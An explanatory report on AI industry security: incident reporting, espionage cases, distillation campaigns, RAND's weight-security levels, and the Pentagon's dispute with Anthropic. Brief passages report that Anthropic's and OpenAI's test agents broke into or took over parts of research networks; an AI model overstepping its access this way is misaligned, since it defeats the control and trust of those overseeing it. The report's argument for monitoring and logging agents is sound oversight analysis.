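Incidents are also easier to report in aviation, because pilots usually know when they have come close to a mountain. AI developers often do not know what their agents have done. Anthropic found its agents' break-ins only when it reviewed old test records. If the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid the duty by not looking for incidents. A reporting law would therefore need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep logs, and to let an outside auditor check both.

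## How do agencies protect AI companies from spies and attackers?

AI companies have sometimes kept quiet about attacks on themselves and about break-ins by their own agents. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the following year that OpenAI had told its staff but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Officials now treat AI companies as among the country's most attractive targets for foreign spies.

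### What is worth stealing

Model weights are the obvious target because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training a model and can remove its safeguards. But the copy needs expensive chips to run, and it loses value as newer models appear. Training methods may be worth more in the long run because they also help a competitor build its next model. Spies also want the designs of chips and data centres, and what employees know but may never have written down, such as which experiments failed.

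Competitors can get some of that knowledge legally by hiring people who have it. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival, though departing employees may not take trade secrets with them. A foreign government can also use an insider who copies files, recruit or deceive an employee, or hack into the company from outside. In June the security firm CrowdStrike judged that groups linked to China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA*. A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

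### Economic espionage and trade-secret theft

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two separate offences, which differ mainly in who is supposed to benefit.

| What prosecutors must prove | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would benefit | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
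| Harm to the owner | No need to prove that the thief expected it | The thief intended it or knew it would happen |
| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce, even if the owner never sells it |
| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |

Under both sections, the information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Prosecutors therefore have a harder time convicting someone who steals from a company with poor security.

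To win an economic espionage case, prosecutors must link the theft to a foreign state. It isn't enough to show that the thief wanted to help a private company abroad, but prosecutors don't have to show that a foreign government asked for the secret or ever received it.

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

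In late 2023, he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he wanted China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to help two organisations controlled by the Chinese government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The stolen pages described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. As far as the department's account shows, they did not include a model's weights. But a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips might find it just as useful as having the weights to know how to get more out of the chips it has.

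To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to help a foreign government or knew that the theft would help one, not just that the secrets were sent abroad. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three engineers for allegedly stealing from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places including Iran. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage.

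### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors have not charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, with either offence. He is charged only with intercepting conversations and has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

Executives used the conference room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked an AI chatbot, among other things, how to make a recorder start when someone speaks and how to encrypt its memory card (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). The queries came from an account associated with his wife, which investigators tied to him through shared identifiers, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

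OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September. Five days later, according to the complaint, a camera showed Alfozan checking behind the television. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that, the same day, security staff found a similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification. Investigators later found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*.

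If those accounts are accurate, prosecutors have strong evidence that Alfozan made recordings, but much less about whom he made them for. He had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh, and prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and baby to leave the day after his arrest. His lawyer answered that he had a US citizenship interview in November, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). His defence denies any foreign plot, and Key4biz reports that prosecutors have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government.

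In October, *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that investigators were considering whether the defendant had planned to share information with Saudi officials. To add that charge, prosecutors would have to identify a trade secret that he took or tried to take, and show that he intended or knew it would benefit the Saudi government. They would not have to prove that he sent anyone a recording. The existing charge does not require proof of a trade secret, or of intent or knowledge that a foreign government would benefit. In a court filing quoted by AFP, prosecutors said his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

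The filing also mentioned two former Twitter employees accused of helping Saudi officials identify critics. A jury convicted one in 2022, but the other left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. The judge refused Alfozan bail in October, then released him in November on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked a court to reverse that decision, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials, and were due to argue their request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

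### Approaches to employees

Alfozan and Ding already worked inside the companies, but intelligence services also approach employees from outside. Many of those approaches never lead to a criminal case. In one story retold by Key4biz, a woman approached an engineer in Google's AI division at a New York gym in 2026. She said she came from a town near his and shared his interest in climbing. He turned down dinner, met her again the next day near his hotel and reported her. Google's security team told him she was very probably a spy.

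A member of that team said suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. That figure comes from one company and includes unproven suspicions, and staff who have read about spies are probably more likely to report strangers. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency recorded about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, only 7% more than the year before.

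Alex Joske, who studies Chinese intelligence at the consultancy Garnaut Global, said that China's Ministry of State Security is willing to use people as sources without telling them whom they are working for. Ekonomist's *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu* includes his comment in its summary of a New York Times report that the ministry has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips.

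### What officials have said about Nvidia and Megaspeed

The most prominent dispute over such contacts involves Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American authorities were investigating whether Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was a Chinese spy. She had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related.

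Officials are also investigating whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have been looking into possible export-control violations by the company since 2024. Jensen Huang says that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed diverted no chips to China, and that Nvidia complied with the law, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy* (2026).

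On 24 November, the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence's office told congressional staff that they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed Alice Huang to spy on Nvidia's chief executive. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang's Affair, Officials Brief Congress*, they also said that China's Ministry of State Security had asked her for information and that she was in contact with it during their relationship. They had no indication that she had given the ministry anything significant. The New York Times reported that officials did not rule out that she had passed on intelligence, according to ABP Live's summary in *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying*.

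Some officials consider anyone who passes information to China a spy. Others said her links were more circumstantial, because Chinese business leaders often have to stay in touch with the security services. Three House committee chairmen had gone further than the November briefing, calling her "a publicly reported People's Republic of China (PRC) intelligence asset" in a letter quoted in Mint's *Troubles mount for Jensen Huang?* (2026). Jensen Huang told House committees on 1 December that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information or that she was a spy. The Chinese government has also denied that she was one.

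He added that he had never received a "defensive intelligence briefing", a formal warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting someone. President Trump had received at least two briefings about the relationship. Officials often hesitate to warn a target because the suspected spy may find out about the investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang officially called to Congress*. This is a serious drawback for a company that relies on the FBI, because agents who want to catch a spy may prefer to watch for months, while the company would want to cut off contact at once.

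### Distillation

A company can distil a competitor's model without an insider or a break-in by sending it many questions, saving the answers and training its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using the companies' models to build competing ones.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from the models since at least late 2024. The companies hid their location by going through resellers known as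 "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. They also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which American developers often hide from customers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The advisory contains little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, well after the original R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also say that Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published with open weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

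It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of copied answers would be a tiny share. They could still matter a lot in the last stages of training, when developers use much smaller sets of examples to teach a model to reason. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November.

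Reuters also reported that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The American agencies accept that the technique is legitimate, but they object to the scale, the disguised accounts and the breach of the companies' terms.

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, and the main criminal laws fit distillation badly. A model's answers are hardly trade secrets, since the company sells them to anyone with a subscription. The model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate, but under federal trade-secret law, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. A defendant would argue that questioning a product is reverse engineering.

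The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar problem. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A customer who pays for a model's answers and then trains a competing model on them seems to be in much the same position. Prosecutors would have a stronger argument if the company had banned the customer, who then came back under a false name.

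Wire fraud may be the best fit, because some of the accounts depended on deception. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money or property through an important lie can be guilty of fraud even if the victim loses nothing financially. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property. They would also have to bring the defendants to the United States, which has no extradition treaty with China.

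The agencies' advice to American companies is mostly technical. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Companies can ask for better proof of identity, vary their models' answers, or quietly switch suspicious customers to a weaker model.

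Secretly giving customers worse answers is risky. A university running a large experiment could trigger the same alerts as a Chinese competitor, then unknowingly publish results about a model it had not used. A business that paid for the best model and got a weaker one might also have good grounds to complain to the FTC. Checking identities first would harm honest customers less, but resellers exist largely to get around such checks.

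### Warnings, intelligence and background checks

Before a theft, the FBI can give companies general briefings on how foreign intelligence services operate, or warn an individual target. If it learns from a seized server or an intelligence report that hackers are already inside a company, it can notify the company. These warnings work only if the right person receives and believes them. In 2015, an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. The switchboard sent him to the help desk, where a contractor was not sure that the caller was an FBI agent, and the hackers stayed in the network for months. In 2019, Justice Department auditors found that the FBI's records of notifications to hacking victims were incomplete and unreliable.

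A frontier AI company should be easier to warn, since it has a large security team and regular contact with the government. In the OpenAI case, though, the company alerted the FBI after its own staff found the recorder. Much of the evidence that identified a suspect then came from the company's cameras and records. The FBI could do things OpenAI could not, such as arrest him before his flight to Riyadh.

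The agencies also want companies to share intelligence with each other. A distillation campaign may spread its requests across several AI developers, cloud providers and resellers, so that none of them sees anything unusual. If they compare account details, they can recognise that the requests come from the same customer. Classified intelligence is harder to share because recipients need security clearances, and a security team of hundreds can't easily act on a warning that only three cleared employees may read.

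A private employer running a background check can look at a candidate's criminal record and past jobs, but it cannot search the files of intelligence agencies. Checks at hiring would also miss someone who develops outside interests later. Ding, for example, began negotiating with a Chinese start-up while he was working at Google. Watching for large uploads to personal accounts and requiring staff to disclose outside work would have been more likely to catch him.

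### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
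| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are useful because they specify which attackers a company can withstand. A company could stop every criminal group and still lose its weights to a determined intelligence service. RAND's researchers thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from national-security agencies to reach it. In the near term, they advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and plan for disloyal insiders.

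Developers have since adopted some of this. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its 2025 safety framework to describe how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, including a limit on how quickly data can leave the systems holding its model weights. A large model's weights are so big that a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, giving security staff a chance to notice.

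None of this has yet produced convincing evidence that a company could keep out a major state. RMF24 cites a recent Financial Times report, based on assessments by RAND, that OpenAI and Anthropic could still be vulnerable to sophisticated hackers working for China and other countries. Anthropic responded that RAND had no access to its systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the details but also means that the public has no independent check on the defences. In July, OpenAI's own test agents took over part of its research network, which is more direct evidence about that company's security.

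### Calls for a larger effort

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that counterintelligence had not kept up with the AI industry. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said Chinese intelligence officers today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that recent presidential orders gave the FBI and intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum research, and that AI has no equivalent framework.

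David Feith, of the Hudson Institute think tank, later gave the committee a more detailed plan in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He wants intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort to identify private companies whose technology has become important enough to attract foreign spies, a point he calls the "counterintelligence threshold". He argues that the government now often learns that a company matters only when it wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion.

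Companies past the threshold could get a named contact, better intelligence and voluntary security assessments. Under a proposed "compact" with frontier AI developers, the government would provide classified warnings, help with vetting and respond quickly to incidents. In return, the companies would meet serious standards for monitoring their networks and controlling who can use sensitive systems.

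Leading AI developers passed any sensible threshold long ago, so the first idea would mainly help smaller companies, including start-ups that have valuable AI technology but few security staff. The compact addresses the problem RAND identified, which is that no company can match a major state's intelligence service on its own. But Feith does not say what would happen to a developer that accepted the government's help and then failed to meet the standards.

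The government may have lost a body that did some of this work, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. The Biden administration created it to keep sensitive technology away from hostile states, and the Justice and Commerce departments led it jointly. It had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, and it coordinated the expanded charges against Ding in early 2025, according to the Justice Department (2025). The Trump administration has since dismantled it, according to the New York Times report summarised by Key4biz.

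The White House rejected the criticism and said counterintelligence arrests rose 42% in 2025. That figure covers all kinds of spying, so it does not show whether agencies are pursuing more technology theft cases. But the Ding prosecution continued under the Justice Department's National Security Division and ended in a conviction. The bigger loss may be coordination with the Commerce Department, whose export-control officials are likely to learn of suspicious chip shipments before prosecutors do.

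### Suspicion, secrecy and trust

Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, and cases like theirs can cast suspicion on every colleague from the same country. American AI research depends heavily on foreign nationals. According to MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States.

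In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. Several of those cases failed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after complaints of bias. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American researchers of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. If frightened researchers go to work in China, China gains the knowledge the United States was trying to protect.

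Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. If a company employs a thousand foreign-born researchers and one is a thief, investigating all of them would take a lot of time and might still miss an American who sells secrets. Screening by nationality could also be illegal, because federal law generally forbids companies to reject citizens or most permanent residents over their national origin or citizenship status. Feith recommends looking at conduct, privileged access and undisclosed affiliations while protecting civil liberties. Ding's uploads and second job would have stood out under this approach regardless of his nationality.

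Tighter security would also hinder research. If fewer people can work with a model's weights, outside scientists have less chance to study its behavior, and colleagues are less likely to notice each other's mistakes. Feith acknowledges that the openness of American laboratories drives innovation but also exposes them to theft. Companies could reduce this conflict by closely guarding weights and unpublished training methods while letting researchers discuss safety findings freely.

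Companies also have reason to ask whether the government can keep their information safe. Suspected Chinese hackers reportedly got into FBI systems in 2026. RMF24 quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington as saying that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law. In 2022, someone posing as a chief executive got into InfraGard, the network the FBI uses to share information with businesses, and copied the contact details of more than 80,000 members.

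A detailed report on an AI company's defences would be much more useful to an attacker than a list of contacts. The FBI can make arrests and obtain foreign intelligence that companies cannot, so companies still have reason to work with it. But they also have good reason to share only what investigators need, and to keep on their own systems anything that would help someone access the model weights.

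### Attacks on people and buildings

AI companies have also faced violence. The Justice Department says that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at a San Francisco home and then tried to set a related business on fire. He is accused of plotting to kill an AI company's chief executive. The home belonged to Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

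Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes firebombs. He also faces an attempted murder charge, which San Francisco's district attorney is handling because trying to kill a private citizen is usually a matter for state law.

In October, American authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a company that supplies data-analysis software to armed forces. According to Key4biz, investigators believe he was acting for the Russian government, which wanted to frighten Palantir's staff because the company supports Ukraine.

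## How far can a government go in compelling or taking over an AI company?

The American government can refuse to buy from an AI company, stop it serving foreigners and sometimes order it to fill a military contract first. No law clearly lets the president take over an AI developer. The main powers, from mild to severe, are these:

| Power | What triggers it | What it makes a company do | Main limit |
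|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company wants government business | Accept the conditions or lose the sale | Officials may not punish a contractor for its speech |
| Exclusion as a supply-chain risk | A finding that someone could sabotage or manipulate a sensitive system | Stop supplying that system, directly or through others | The wording of two statutes |
| Export controls | A national-security or foreign-policy concern | Get a licence before giving foreigners controlled technology | Cannot force a company to make or hand over anything |
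| Defense Production Act | A finding that an order is necessary for national defence | Accept the order and fill it first | Normally covers only what the company already supplies |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Stop dealing with certain foreigners | Exempts "informational materials" |
| Secrecy order | A patent application that an agency thinks dangerous to publish | Keep the invention secret | Misses inventions that nobody tries to patent |
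| Seizure | An act of Congress | Give up control | *Youngstown* (1952), and the duty to pay compensation |

In 2026 the Defense Department used the first two against Anthropic and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department used export controls against the company in June.

### The two forbidden uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic set looser terms of use for the military than for the public, and allowed offensive hacking. But the military terms always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the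 Northern District of California.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

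The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having any say. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Michael complained, more practically, that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which he considered a bad arrangement during a battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

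The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits. Anthropic could not enforce even those limits by technical means, because it could not see the military's prompts or switch off a model once the military had it.

### An ultimatum, then a ban

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

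The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth went further and announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the announcement would have barred a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two procurement laws. In a four-page memorandum giving the reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

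Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. In the California case, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged there in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Congress passed it in 2010 with attacks on the military's networks in mind. Lin held that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms does not pose that danger. She also found that officials had skipped required steps, given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and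 punished it for publicly criticising them.

Her order permanently blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's instruction to contractors, and the designation, but the Pentagon may still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The court applied a 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version after delivery. The majority relied instead on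 the training and on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that a broader reading would let officials blacklist any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction they dislike.

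Her worry seems justified. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could apply to an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so officials could exclude any of them under this reading. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

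The two courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for the publicity, because it was willing to keep negotiating at the same time. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had pursued business with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy, and concluded that the contract was the real cause. Hegseth's announcement, which accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", supports Lin's view. The timing gives some support to the D.C. Circuit's, since the measures came when the contract deadline did.

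### How the dispute stands

The exclusion under the 2018 law has stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April. Contractors therefore may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it in other work, and civilian agencies can buy it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three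 major cases since 2018.

Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two in the court record, and he did not explain the difference. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", though the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

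OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI that sound very similar to those it would not accept from Anthropic. The contracts may differ in who decides what counts as a violation. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater".

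### A poor way to change a company's terms

The Pentagon had a good reason not to buy Claude. Soldiers need to know that a tool will work, and voters can't remove a chief executive the way they can a president. It also had some reason to act against contractors' use of Claude, since a supplier could have built it into a military system even after the Pentagon ended its own contract, but neither reason required a ban on unrelated business.

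That wider ban was the part most likely to make Anthropic give in, because once the Pentagon had stopped being a customer, it had little leverage unless it could take other customers with it. After Lin blocked the ban, Anthropic could withstand losing the Pentagon's business. It kept both limits, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's value had passed $900 billion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

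The case may also lead other developers to prefer vaguer contract terms, which would leave the military less certain of what it has bought. Anthropic wrote its limits into a contract, where the Pentagon could read them and choose another supplier.

### The June directive on suppliers

A military with several suppliers can manage without a company that refuses to cooperate. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the best models "from multiple vendors". He blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

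Agencies must also make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. They can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers.

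In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, thinks the memorandum's clause on disabling systems settles who controls a model after delivery, but not who decides what the military may lawfully do with it. He wants Congress to decide. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in the same piece what the United States gains by depriving itself of a leading company's technology and talent.

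Diversification is a milder remedy than blacklisting for the same problem, but it depends on the suppliers having different policies. If OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse to let their models direct weapons, a second contract does not help with that use, and the military would need a more willing company, an open-weight model or its own system. The memorandum lets agencies develop AI internally where a commercial product would not meet their security or mission needs.

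### Orders to stop selling, and orders to sell

Export controls can hurt a company more than losing the Pentagon's business. Anthropic found this in June, when a letter from the commerce secretary led it to withdraw two models from everyone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets officials control technology for national-security reasons, and export regulations let them tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Letting a foreign employee in California see controlled technology can count as an export to that employee's country.

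Such a letter is also hard to challenge. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which Lin found Hegseth's designation arbitrary. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic might have pointed out that the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export. But the department lifted the controls within weeks, and no court considered the question.

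The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Officials routinely use such orders for military equipment, but it is less clear that they could use one to make an AI company remove a usage policy.

Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have said that Claude without the two limits was not a product it sold. The government would have answered that the limits were only contract terms, so the product was the same, and that the department can override these grounds for refusal. The government's argument is fairly good for a model that already exists. It would be much weaker if officials ordered a company to train a new model without refusals, because the company would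 have to design something it had chosen not to make.

The Pentagon's threat to call Anthropic essential to national security conflicts with the claim that the company might sabotage its own model, because a government would not force a suspected saboteur to supply its army. Lin also saw a contradiction between making that threat and then calling Anthropic a danger, but a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, which is roughly how the Pentagon saw Anthropic.

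### Emergencies and secrecy

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency. A president could use it to stop American developers from serving Chinese customers or taking certain foreign investors' money. In 2020, however, judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under the act, partly because Congress had exempted informational materials such as films and publications. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The act allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack, so a president could not use it to take over an American company.

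Secrecy orders are narrower still. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation, but those who disclose the invention risk up to two years in prison. Thousands of these orders are in force. But the act does not cover a training method that an AI developer keeps as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Only the Atomic Energy Act goes further, by making some nuclear information secret without an order.

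### Seizure and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed steel and that the Constitution gave him the power to act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize industries in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and courts still use his test.

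A president who seized an AI company today would face the objection that Congress had not authorised it. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose operator refuses certain military orders. However, it applies to articles and materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and a general-purpose model does not clearly qualify.

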